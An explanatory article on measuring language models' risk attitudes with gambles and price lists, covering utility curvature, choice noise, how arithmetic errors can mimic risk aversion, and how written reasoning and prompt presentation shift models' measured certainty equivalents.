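# Chain-of-thought reasoning and calculator tools as controls when measuring language models' risk attitudes

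## What does it mean to measure a language model's risk attitude?

A risk attitude is the pattern of caution or boldness in a set of choices with uncertain payoffs. Economists have long measured it in people by offering them simple gambles. Researchers now offer similar ones to large language models, partly because people have begun to use these models to negotiate for them and to advise on saving and investing. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that people who delegate such decisions can't specify in advance what they would want in every case, so the model's own default determines the remaining choices.

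A typical question offers the model a choice between 8 tokens for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. (Tokens here are points in a game, not units of text.) The gamble pays 10 tokens on average. A model that takes the 8 may be averse to risk, or it may have miscalculated the gamble's average payoff or not calculated it at all. The choice is the same in each case, so researchers try to tell the cases apart by changing how much calculating the model can do or has to do. They let it reason in writing, state the average payoff in the prompt, or offer it a calculator.

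### Expected value, certainty equivalent and risk premium

A gamble is an option with several possible payoffs, each with a stated probability. Its expected value is the sum of those payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a gamble with equal chances of paying 20 tokens or nothing has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the chooser is as likely to take as the gamble. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes it as the expected value that someone will forgo for greater certainty. A positive premium means risk aversion, a negative one means risk seeking, and zero means risk neutrality.

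Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018) note in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists* that one choice is not enough to determine a certainty equivalent. A model that takes 8 sure tokens over the gamble has a certainty equivalent below 8, which could be 7.9 or 3. Experimenters therefore use a price list, a series of choices between one gamble and a rising sure amount. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) built one for this same gamble in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, with sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one.

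Suppose a model chooses the gamble over a sure 5, 6 or 7 tokens, but takes the sure amount when it is 8 or more. Its certainty equivalent is then between 7 and 8. The usual estimate is the midpoint, 7.5, and *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) also uses the midpoint. The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, so the risk premium is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 tokens, a quarter of the expected value.

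The list locates the switch only to within a step, which Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006) count as one of the method's main disadvantages in *Elicitation using multiple price list formats*. This matters most near risk neutrality. A sure 10 is a tie for a risk-neutral model. If the model always takes the sure amount at the tie, it switches between 9 and 10, and the midpoint is 9.5. A premium of half a token on this list is therefore no evidence of caution, and Mikaelson and colleagues treat a reading of about 9.5 as perfect risk neutrality. The signs of published premiums can also mislead, because Mikaelson and colleagues subtract in the opposite order when they report how premiums change with the stakes, so their negative percentages there mean aversion.

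Some lists vary the probabilities instead of a sure amount. The best-known, from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002), has ten rows, each with a safer gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both gambles, the chance of the higher payoff rises from one in ten in the first row to certainty in the last. A risk-neutral person chooses the safer gamble in the first four rows and then switches to the riskier one. About two thirds of Holt and Laury's participants switched later, even at these small stakes.

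The way a question is presented can change the answer. Freeman and colleagues offered online workers $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. When the question stood alone, 23% took the gamble, and when it was one line of a list, 45% did. Their explanation is that participants given the list were paid for one line drawn at random, so the "certain" $3 was no longer quite certain. This doesn't obviously apply to a model that is paid nothing, but a list also shows the model the other amounts, which could affect its choices. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore compare showing all eleven amounts together with presenting each in a separate conversation.

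Some researchers skip the list and ask for the number directly. A prompt in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model $100 and asks for the most it would pay to play a gamble. This is quicker, but Holt and Laury avoided prices because people tend to name low prices when they buy a lottery and high prices when they sell one. The same person can therefore look risk averse as a buyer and risk seeking as a seller.

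### Utility and its curvature

Economists usually explain a risk premium with a utility function, u(x), which assigns a value to each payoff x. They assume the chooser compares options by average utility rather than average payoff. If the function is concave, each additional token adds less utility than the one before, so 20 tokens are worth less than twice as much as 10, and a sure amount below 10 can be worth as much as the gamble. A linear function implies risk neutrality, and a convex one implies risk seeking.

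The most common form has constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) applies this formula to language models. The single parameter r sets the curvature. At r = 0 utility equals the payoff and the chooser is risk neutral; a positive r means risk aversion and a negative r risk seeking. (At r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the natural logarithm takes its place.)

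The example model's r follows from its certainty equivalent, because 7.5 sure tokens must have the same utility as the gamble. For any r below 1 the utility of nothing is zero, and the division by 1−r cancels on both sides:

7.5^(1−r) = 0.5 × 20^(1−r)

(7.5 / 20)^(1−r) = 0.5

1−r = ln 0.5 / ln 0.375 ≈ 0.71

So r is about 0.29. The list only places the certainty equivalent between 7 and 8, so r could be anywhere from 0.24 (at 8) to 0.34 (at 7). Holt and Laury label people with an r between 0.15 and 0.41 "slightly risk averse".

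Unlike a single certainty equivalent, r also gives predictions for other gambles. If r is 0.29, an even chance of 20 or 5 tokens should have a certainty equivalent of about 11.8, compared with an expected value of 12.5. If the experimenter multiplies every payoff by a hundred, the certainty equivalent should also grow a hundredfold. People do not generally behave this way. Holt and Laury's participants became sharply more risk averse when the payoffs were multiplied by twenty and actually paid.

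Fitting a utility function gives a value of r for almost any set of answers, even answers that no utility function describes. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, therefore insist that researchers check how well the function predicts a model's choices before interpreting its shape. For one of their models, the best candidate function predicted only 60% of a series of choices between two options. Mikaelson and colleagues report certainty equivalents and premiums instead of fitting a utility function.

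Even when the fit is good, curvature combines a dislike of risk with the diminishing usefulness of the payoff. Someone who turns down a small chance of a fortune may dislike the risk or have no use for a fortune. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the two.

### Repeated answers and the choice curve

So far the example model has switched cleanly at 8 tokens. But a language model generates text by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Mikaelson and colleagues asked each of the eleven questions 50 times, for a total of 550 answers to one version of the prompt. A choice curve plots, for each sure amount, the share of answers in which the model chose it.

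To summarise the curve they fit a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here x is the sure amount, and the fitting procedure looks for the a and b that make the observed answers most probable. (A small penalty on extreme values keeps the fit stable when the answers are almost unanimous.) The curve crosses 50% where a + bx = 0, that is, at x = −a/b. This crossing is the certainty equivalent. The number b is the steepness, and it measures something else, as two invented models with the same crossing at 7.5 tokens show:

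| Sure amount | Takes it, steep curve (b = 5) | Takes it, shallow curve (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0% | 22% |
| 7 tokens | 8% | 44% |
| 8 tokens | 92% | 56% |
| 10 tokens | 100% | 78% |
| 15 tokens | 100% | 98% |

Both curves have a risk premium of 2.5 tokens. The steep curve is close to a rule, "take 8 or more". With the shallow curve, a single answer reveals little, because the model accepts 5 tokens in about one run out of five and rejects 10 equally often. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gives steepness its own parameter, called decisiveness, separate from risk preference.

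Some of the steepness comes from the experimenter's settings. A model produces each unit of text by scoring every candidate and drawing one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest score. Buchanan and Foster prove that when the choice is a single unit, such as "A" or "B", this procedure is mathematically identical to a standard economic model in which random noise disturbs each option's utility. Temperature sets the size of the noise. Lowering it steepens the curve, which becomes a step near zero. The crossing does not move, because the two options are equally likely exactly where their scores are equal. This guarantee no longer holds when a model writes out its reasoning first, because temperature then affects every word leading to the choice.

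*Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that common statistical models can assign one person higher risk aversion and less noise than another, and still predict that this person will take more risks when the stakes grow. So even when researchers estimate risk aversion and noise together, two language models' values of r are hard to compare if their choice curves differ much in steepness.

### Preference, error and noise

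All these measures use expected value as their reference point, but maximizing expected value is the right choice only for a risk-neutral chooser. Buchanan and Foster write that when ends conflict, "no choice is correct in the abstract", because preference, not analysis, settles the trade-off. A model can take 8 sure tokens, giving up 2 tokens of expected value, without making an arithmetic error.

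A deviation, meaning a choice of the option with the lower expected value, can have several causes. The model may correctly value the gamble at 10 on average and still take the 8, which would be a preference. It may have computed the gamble's value wrongly or not at all, which is a miscalculation. Or the answer may be choice noise, and the next run of the same prompt would go the other way. Repetition helps with noise that favours neither option, which flattens the curve but leaves the crossing where it was. It does not help with an error that recurs in the same direction, which can shift the crossing just as a preference would.

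Some questions have a right answer regardless of risk attitude. The last row of Holt and Laury's list offers a choice between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85, and even the most cautious person who wants money should take the larger sum. An instruction can also make one answer right. If the model is told to maximise expected tokens, taking the 8 is wrong. In their basic prompt, Mikaelson and colleagues set no such standard and ask only which option is better for the model.

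A language model's risk attitude is the pattern in its choices involving risk, whatever produces it. "Preference" is a stronger term. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use it for stable dispositions to choose. That definition is enough for measuring risk attitudes, and it doesn't imply that the model experiences anything or minds losing. A preference about risk must also persist when the model calculates the options' values correctly, because a model that undervalued every gamble through the same arithmetic error would also choose consistently.

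### Four conditions

Experimenters look for that remainder by comparing answers under different conditions. In the direct-answer condition, the model must give only its choice, with no written reasoning first. For example, the prompt in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* tells the model to answer only "A" or "B". In the reasoning condition, the model produces step-by-step text before it chooses, either because the prompt asks for it (prompted reasoning, often called chain-of-thought) or because its developer trained it to do so (built-in reasoning). With a supplied expected value, the prompt states what the gamble is worth on average, so the model doesn't have to compute it. With tool access, the model can call a calculator or run code before it chooses.

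The conditions can overlap. In their experiment on financial stakes, Mikaelson and colleagues use a prompt that states the gamble's expected value and also asks the model to explain its reasoning before it answers. Comparing a certainty equivalent from that prompt with one from a bare direct-answer prompt does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the first prompt also supplies the expected value.

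## How can a calculation error look like risk aversion?

An analyst who estimates a risk premium or a value of r from a set of choices assumes that the chooser valued each gamble correctly. If it didn't, the error becomes part of the estimate. This can happen when the chooser makes the same mistake every time or answers partly at random.

### The same mistake every time

Suppose a gamble pays $84 with 37% probability and $11 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.37 × 84 + 0.63 × 11 = 31.08 + 6.93 = $38.01, so a risk-neutral chooser should turn down a sure $35. But if the chooser forgets the second product, it values the gamble at $31.08 and takes the $35.

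The analyst sees only the choice. Assuming correct arithmetic and constant relative risk aversion, the analyst looks for the values of r at which $35 has at least as much utility as the gamble. For r below 1, the condition is:

35^(1−r) ≥ 0.37 × 84^(1−r) + 0.63 × 11^(1−r)

This holds once r reaches about 0.19, in the range that Holt and Laury label "slightly risk averse". A full price list would make the estimate worse, because the chooser would switch near $31.08. The apparent risk premium would then be $6.93, which is the value of the forgotten branch, and the estimated r would be about 0.43.

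However, the error does not behave like a preference across different gambles. If the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, forgetting the second payoff does not change the gamble's calculated value, so the same chooser looks risk neutral. If the second payoff is a loss, forgetting it makes the gamble look better than it is, and the chooser appears to seek risk.

Other errors can overvalue or undervalue a gamble, depending on the probabilities. A chooser that ignores the probabilities and averages the two payoffs values the original gamble at $47.50, which is too high. If the chance of $84 rises to 90%, the expected value becomes $76.70, but the chooser still values the gamble at $47.50, which is far too low. This chooser would look risk seeking when the large prize is unlikely and risk averse when it is likely. People show roughly that pattern with gambles over gains, which is one reason economists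 began to ask how much of the pattern is due to mistakes.

### Partly random answers

In Holt and Laury's ten-row list, a risk-neutral chooser makes four safe choices and then six risky ones. Suppose it settles 40% of its answers by flipping a coin. It then makes the safe choice 80% of the time in each of the first four rows and 20% of the time in each of the last six, so the expected number of safe choices rises from 4 to 4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.4.

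An analyst who scores the list by counting safe choices would read 4.4 as mild risk aversion. In a single pass, this chooser makes five or more safe choices about 46% of the time and three or fewer only about 23% of the time. The bias comes from the layout of the list. Risk neutrality produces four safe choices and pure coin flipping produces five on average, so adding coin flips to risk-neutral answers raises the expected count. If the risk-neutral switch came after the sixth row instead, the same chooser would average 5.6 safe choices and appear to seek risk.

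The choice curve still crosses 50% between rows four and five, where this chooser's share of safe choices drops from 80% to 20%. Coin flips cannot push a risk-neutral chooser's expected number of safe choices above five, so an average of six or seven needs another explanation.

*Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the layout effect in people. Earlier experiments had found that people with higher scores on cognitive tests were less risk averse. Andersson and colleagues suspected that people with lower scores were instead answering more randomly. They gave a large sample of the Danish population several choice tasks, in which random answers biased the measure of risk aversion in different directions. The correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion was negative or positive depending on the task, which is hard to reconcile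 with a real difference in preferences.

Randomness can also move the crossing if it enters before the comparison and the chooser corrects for it. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) models people as perceiving amounts of money imprecisely, much as they perceive brightness or weight. Because a single impression is unreliable, they adjust it towards the amounts they usually encounter. This correction is sensible, but it makes large and small amounts look more alike than they are.

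The size of the effect depends on a number β between 0 and 1, which is lower when perception is less precise. A ratio between two amounts looks like the true ratio raised to the power β. Take β = 0.71 and the choice between 8 sure tokens and a 50% chance of 20. The prize is 2.5 times the sure amount, but it looks only 2.5^0.71 ≈ 1.9 times as large. An even chance of winning requires a prize at least twice the sure amount, so the chooser takes the 8. For a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing, the certainty equivalent is:

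C = X × p^(1/β)

With X = 20, p = 0.5 and β = 0.71, this formula gives a certainty equivalent of about 7.5 tokens. The power utility function with r = 0.29 gives the same answer, because the two formulas are identical for gambles of this type whenever β = 1 − r. We therefore cannot tell from a certainty equivalent whether the chooser values additional tokens less or perceives the numbers imprecisely. In the model of Khaw and colleagues, however, less precise perception both lowers the crossing and makes choices noisier, which flattens the choice curve. A utility function alone does not predict how steep the curve is.

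### Gambles with the risk removed

To test whether people misvalue gambles, Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, removed the risk and kept the arithmetic. The experiment used sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contain $25 each and the other ten are empty. In the gamble, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays out its contents. In what Oprea calls the gamble's "deterministic mirror", the experimenter pays a hundredth of the total in all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Participants completed price lists for 12 gambles and their 12 mirrors, with either all the gambles or all the mirrors first.

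A mirror has a correct value regardless of risk attitude, and valuing this one at anything other than $22.50 can only lose money. Yet participants valued both mirrors and gambles below expected value when the $25 was likely and above expected value when it was unlikely, and did the reverse when the boxes contained losses. Those who made larger errors with mirrors also deviated further from expected value with gambles. The result persisted in versions with simpler numbers, with another method of eliciting values, and with university participants who had more training and higher pay. Oprea concludes that much of what economists interpret as risk preference is systematic error that arises because it is hard to combine many payoffs into one value.

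Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and blamed the results on a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one mistake in the comprehension questions. Errors were more common for mirrors (67.5% of participants) than for gambles (38.8%). Among the quarter who made no errors, the median valuation of a mirror matched its expected value, and the resemblance between mirrors and gambles largely disappeared.

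Simonsohn explained on the research-methods blog Data Colada how confusion could create the resemblance, through the same mechanism as in the coin flips above. Someone who switches at a random row of a price list running from $0 to $25 will value everything at $12.50 on average, which is too little for a mirror worth $22.50 and too much for one worth $2.50.

In his reply, Oprea pointed out that the median hides part of the distribution. Among participants without comprehension errors, the mean valuations of mirrors still deviated from expected value in the familiar directions, and the correlation between a person's errors with mirrors and deviations with gambles remained about as strong. The two sides' figures are compatible, since the median would be correct and the mean would not if most of these participants valued the mirrors correctly and a minority made large errors in the same direction.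 The disagreement is then about how many people the complexity explanation covers. Sohn (2025) announced a separate critique in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, about whether the elicitation method gives people reason to report their true valuation of a mirror.

Even a perfect match between the two sets of valuations may not be evidence of arithmetic errors in the gambles. A participant who mistakes a mirror for a gamble will treat it with whatever caution he or she applies to gambles. The match would then result from applying a risk preference to a riskless question.

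### Experiments that make people work through the numbers

In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations against each other in seven experiments with more than 4,000 participants. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but a perfect ability to optimise, would have chosen differently.

In the main experiment, 999 Americans chose between a sure sum and a gamble on $30. The sure sum was a dollar above the gamble's expected value in about half of the questions and a dollar below it in the rest, so a risk-neutral person would take it about half the time. Each question also had a riskless version, which replaced the gamble with a second sure sum written as a formula, such as (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 28). Some participants had to fill in a table with the probability and payoff of every possible outcome before each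 choice. Others filled in the tables after making all their choices. Two later experiments added a prominent reminder that the riskless questions involved no risk, and one of these used the same pictures for both kinds of question, as Oprea had done.

| Condition | Took the sure sum over the gamble | Took the plain sum over the formula | Mistakes in riskless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 64% | 24% |
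| Table before each choice | 74% | 55% | 11% |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 56% | 20% |
| Same pictures, no reminder | 78% | 60% | 31% |
| Same pictures, with reminder | 76% | 53% | 27% |

(The last column also counts questions in which both options were formulas.)

When people filled in a table before answering, their mistakes on riskless questions fell by more than half, and the bias towards the plain sum shrank from 14 percentage points to 5. Choices between the sure sum and the gamble hardly changed. If a shared arithmetic error had caused both patterns, both should have weakened. People who filled in a gamble's table correctly were also more likely to take the sure sum (75%) than those who made an error (67%), the opposite of what we would expect if misunderstanding caused the caution.

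The tables also show that in 12% of the riskless questions, participants mistakenly entered different payoffs for different outcomes, as if they were facing a gamble. In those cases they took the plain sum 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they recognised that there was no risk. This supports the suspicion that people apply their caution about gambles to questions that only resemble gambles.

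In another experiment, 300 participants had to calculate the formulas. When only one option was a formula, they got it right 91% of the time, and their errors did not favour either option. But in 13% of all riskless questions, they chose the option that was worth less by their own calculation. They took the plain sum 94% of the time when their calculation favoured it, but took the formula only 74% of the time when their calculation favoured the formula. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that people distrust their own arithmetic and therefore treat a sum they have calculated as slightly uncertain. They found modest support for this in a follow-up with 375 participants, which varied which option needed calculating. When the second option was worth more, people chose it 93% of the time if only the first needed calculating, and 84% of the time if only the second did. So people can calculate correctly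 and still look risk averse because they doubt the result.

None of these experiments required participants to calculate a gamble's expected value. No participant chose both before and after calculating, so the comparisons are between different groups of people. In the experiment with compulsory calculation, participants calculated only the riskless formulas. They took the sure sum over the gamble 70% of the time, a little below the 76% in the most similar condition of the main experiment.

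Self-reports provide some evidence on this. In the first experiment with a reminder, 82% of participants said they had calculated for the riskless questions, but only 48% said so for the gambles. Many people apparently never compute a gamble's average value. Yet participants who said they calculated for the riskless questions still chose the sure sum over the gamble 78% of the time. They were evidently willing to do this kind of calculation, but that did not make them risk neutral.

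In one comparison the choices about gambles did change. Participants in the experiment with identical pictures answered the two kinds of question in separate blocks, and those who faced the gambles second took the sure sum only 66% of the time. This may reflect fatigue rather than practice with averages making them less cautious. Tired participants who answer more randomly would move towards 50% on both kinds of question, and mistakes in riskless questions also rose, from 29% to 50%, when those questions came second. Bernheim and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause.

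The tables also miss some errors. They cover probabilities and payoffs but not the average, and about a quarter of the mistakes in riskless questions came from participants whose tables were correct. A person could likewise describe a gamble perfectly and then misjudge its value. But Bernheim and colleagues are wary of testing for this by stating the average in the question. People whose choices change may have taken the statement as a hint about what the experimenter wants, while those whose choices stay the same may have already taken the average into account. Both problems also arise when researchers give a language model the expected value.

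In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their choices conflicted with standard axioms of rational choice, and invited them to reconsider. The students changed some of their choices, and on average the revised choices fitted almost all of the axioms better. But a risk-averse person can satisfy the axioms, so this isn't evidence that risk aversion itself was the mistake.

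Confidence ratings have not settled the matter. Bernheim and colleagues found that people were more confident when they took the sure sum. When asked why they doubted a choice involving a gamble, people most often answered that they couldn't know what they would get. Bernheim and colleagues infer that low confidence often reflects the risk in the chosen option and is a poor sign of a bad decision. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the survey with 206 participants and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the answers that ranked this reason highest, participants added that the uncertain payoff made it hard to tell which option was best.

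Enke and Graeber also examined 948 choices between a gamble and a sure sum from an existing dataset, where each person answered the same question five times. People contradicted themselves more often when the gamble's payoffs were more spread out (the correlation with the logarithm of the variance was 0.53). The coin-flip example above assumed that 40% of answers were random in every row. If riskier gambles produce more random answers, any bias from noise will also vary with risk, which makes it easier to mistake for an attitude to risk.

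### From people to language models

The same identification problem arises with language models, because it comes from inferring risk attitudes from choices. A model that forgets the $11 branch in a direct answer will produce the same r as a person who forgets it. A researcher can also easily construct a mirror for a model by offering it a choice between a sure $35 and "37% of $84 plus 63% of $11, paid for certain". The dispute over Oprea's experiment suggests also asking the model whether the second amount can vary, since it could prefer the $35 either because it made an arithmetic error or because it mistook the formula for a gamble.

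The usual explanation for such errors in people is that calculation takes time and attention, and some participants in the study by Bernheim and colleagues said that it was too much effort. This explanation does not apply as easily to language models, which don't get bored or guess to save effort. In the direct-answer condition, a model skips the written steps because the experimenter has told it to. Human error rates are therefore no guide to how often models miscalculate. Researchers can also ask a model each question in a fresh conversation, which rules out the fatigue and order effects that complicate the human results.

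Incentives also differ between people and models. Bernheim and colleagues paid one participant in five according to a randomly selected choice. In one condition, those participants received the money only if they had also filled in the table correctly. This reduced errors in the tables for gambles from 13% to 9% but left the choices practically unchanged. Researchers usually pay a model nothing, whatever it chooses, so they cannot test whether higher pay would make it calculate more carefully.

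Bernheim and colleagues also describe a shortcut that can make a risk-averse person look risk neutral. If weighing risk is harder than doing the sums, the person may simply choose the option with the higher expected value when little is at stake. A model that writes out its reasoning could do something similar, calculating both expected values and picking the larger without considering risk. Its choices would then move towards risk neutrality even if its answers without written reasoning had contained no arithmetic errors.

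## Does asking a model to reason before answering change its measured risk attitude?

A model that may answer only "A" or "B" has to do any arithmetic within the single pass of computation that produces the letter. For a gamble that pays $84 with 37% probability and $11 otherwise, the expected value takes two products and a sum. If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the model can write down each product and then add them, because it generates each new word from all the text so far. The result can still be wrong, since an error in either product carries over into the sum.

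Asking a model to reason before answering affects more than its arithmetic. While explaining its choice, the model can bring in other considerations, such as what a prudent investor would do or whether the chooser can afford a loss. In one of the more realistic scenarios Mikaelson and colleagues tried, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had to choose between two investments for a teachers' pension fund. It calculated that the riskier one had the higher expected return, then chose the safer one because the fund owed its members fixed pensions. Asking for reasoning may also suggest that the question has a correct answer, and the usual textbook answer is the option with the higher expected value.

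Reasoning could therefore shrink a risk premium either because the model stops undervaluing the gamble or because it starts choosing by expected value. It could also increase the premium if the model focuses on what might go wrong. The certainty equivalent alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the difficulty of the arithmetic and the rest of the prompt also matter.

### The same model with and without the request

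The cleanest test is to ask the same model the same question with and without a request for reasoning. Mikaelson and colleagues did this with fifteen OpenAI models, covering five generations from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 in three sizes (full, mini and nano). The models answered the token price list from the first section, choosing between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a rising sure amount. The researchers asked the models to explain their thinking before answering in one condition and to give only the answer in the other. The basic prompt does tell the model to "internally assess" the options, but this gives it no extra room to calculate, because built-in reasoning was off in both conditions.

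The earlier models came closer to risk neutrality when they wrote out their reasoning. They also did so when all eleven sure amounts appeared together rather than in separate conversations. Mikaelson and colleagues plot the certainty equivalents for each condition, but in their discussion they describe only the direction of the differences, not their size.

Averaged over the conditions with and without reasoning, the full-size GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, which puts a rough limit on the effect of reasoning. If reasoning had made the model completely risk neutral, with a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, its direct answers would have had to average about 5.6 (assuming that both conditions count equally). At that average, it would have taken almost every sure amount on the list when answering directly. A partial shift towards neutrality seems more likely.

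A risk-neutral model has a reading of about 9.5 if it always takes the sure amount when that ties with the gamble at 10 tokens. The reading is 10 if the model chooses at random at the tie, and 10.5 if it always gambles there. Any reading from 9.5 to 10.5 is therefore compatible with risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 mini, at 10.02, as risk seeking, but a risk-neutral model that chose at random at the tie would also have a reading of about 10.

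Among the full-size models, the average rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models took a less regular path. The nano models fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, before all three sizes of GPT-5.6 came within half a token of neutrality. These generations differ in training and in much else, so the trend isn't an effect of written reasoning. It does show where such an effect is still possible. If GPT-5.6 is neutral on average, its direct answers are probably close to neutral too, and a request to reason has little left to change in this gamble. (At higher stakes, GPT-5.6 Sol did become somewhat risk averse.)

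Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are increasingly "able and inclined" to solve the task by computing expected value. The expected value is the same however the experimenter words the question, which would explain why newer models are also less sensitive to wording and order. On this account, an early model that answers directly cannot easily compute the gamble's value and compare it with the sure amount, but it can if it reasons in writing first.

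The weak point is that this gamble's expected value is half of 20, which takes almost no calculation. GPT-4.1 could probably work this out without writing it down, and in the explanations that Mikaelson and colleagues examined from other older models, the stated expected values were rarely wrong. Reasoning may therefore affect the choice more by making the model inclined to compare expected values than by making it able to. When a model has to explain its choice between a sure 8 and half a chance of 20, an expected-value comparison is the most obvious thing to write, and a model that has just written that 10 is greater than 8 will probably choose the gamble. GPT-4.1's direct answer could have reflected a cautious habit that involved no calculation.

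### Showing all the amounts together

The presentation effect also has more than one possible explanation. The amounts run from 5 to 15, so the middle of the list is 10, which is also the gamble's expected value. A model that sees the whole list and switches near the middle will look risk neutral even if it has calculated nothing. Mikaelson and colleagues recognise that the range can serve as a reference point, so they present each choice separately in most of their other experiments. A list from 2 to 12 tokens would help distinguish the explanations, because its middle is 7. A model that calculates should still switch near 10, while one that looks for the middle should switch earlier.

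A later comparison also suggests that presentation affects more than the ease of calculation. Mikaelson and colleagues tested four current models with their providers' default reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent differed by 1.46 tokens between the two presentations, a larger change than they got by reordering the options or changing the answer format. The difference was zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Calculating half of 20 can't have been too difficult for Claude Opus 5, so it was probably responding to the other amounts on the list or to the different form of the task.

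### When the prompt already gives the expected return

Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, to choose between two annual investment portfolios. The prompt stated each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around that average. For example, one portfolio might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Because the prompt gave the expected returns, the models didn't have to calculate them, so any effect of reasoning must come from something other than that calculation.

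In the main experiment the model replied with a single letter, and Buchanan and Foster read the scores it gave to "A" and "B" just before that letter. In a further test, they told the model to explain its reasoning before making a final choice. They assume that a portfolio's value V depends on its expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

The number β measures risk aversion and is zero for a risk-neutral chooser. The gap between the two scores is then:

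score of A − score of B = α + κ(V_A − V_B)

Here the scale κ measures how strongly a difference in value affects the choice, as the steepness of a choice curve does. The number α is the advantage the first option gets from its position, whatever that option contains.

The table gives their estimates without and then with written reasoning. The last column, calculated from β, expresses risk aversion as the expected return a model would require from a portfolio with a standard deviation of 20% to value it as much as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. A risk-neutral chooser would require 5%.

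| Model | Position advantage (α) | Scale (κ) | Risk aversion (β) | Required return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 → 2.63 | 0.039 → 0.182 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 | 8.1% → 6.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 → 1.52 | 0.098 → 0.237 | 0.0114 → 0.0065 | 9.1% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 → 2.13 | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.0079 → 0.0097 | 7.6% → 8.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 → −1.14 | 0.311 → 0.608 | 0.0031 → 0.0039 | 5.9% → 6.2% |

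Reasoning made choices more deterministic in all four models, though only slightly in Gemma 2. If two portfolios differed in value by 10 units and position had no effect, Llama would choose the better one about 60% of the time without reasoning and about 86% with it. Risk aversion fell in Llama and Ministral and rose in Gemma and Qwen, but none of the four became risk neutral.

Changing a few words in the prompt can move a model's estimated risk aversion (β) about as much as asking for reasoning does, and sometimes more. Buchanan and Foster report no standard errors for the estimates with reasoning, but they repeated the direct-answer experiment with two other wordings of the prompt. Across the three wordings, Llama's β ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0091 and Ministral's from 0.0043 to 0.0114. Both models' estimates with reasoning fall inside these ranges, while Gemma's and Qwen's are a little above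 their highest direct-answer estimates. It is therefore risky to read much into any one model's shift.

The scale estimates also need care because they don't mean quite the same thing in the two conditions. In a direct answer, the gap between the scores shows how close the decision was. After a written explanation, the model has usually committed to an answer, so the scores at the final letter mostly reflect that conclusion. A large gap may then hide a lot of variation between explanations. Repeating the whole answer many times, as Mikaelson and colleagues did, captures this variation.

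### Position bias under reasoning

In Buchanan and Foster's test, asking for an explanation made the position advantage several times larger in three models, and in Qwen it reversed the advantage to favour the second option. We might have expected an explanation to direct a model's attention to the content of the options and away from their order.

Part of this could be a side effect of the larger scale, since a model with more extreme scores will have a larger α even if position matters no more than before. Dividing α by κ corrects for this and gives the difference in value that offsets the position advantage, where one unit of value is roughly one percentage point of expected return. By this measure, position became more important relative to content in all four models. The offsetting difference rose from 4.5 to 14.4 units for Llama, from 3.9 to 6.4 for Ministral, and from 2.9 to 8.2 for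 Gemma. For Qwen, it went from 1.0 in favour of the first option to 1.9 in favour of the second.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that written reasoning may introduce new path dependence or rationalise a bias that was already there. For example, a model that begins by listing the merits of option A may continue in that direction and choose it. The evidence comes from four small models and one reasoning prompt, so it is too early to treat this as a general effect of reasoning. But order can still matter in a much more capable model. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent in the token game differed by 0.95 tokens depending on whether the sure amount or the gamble came first.

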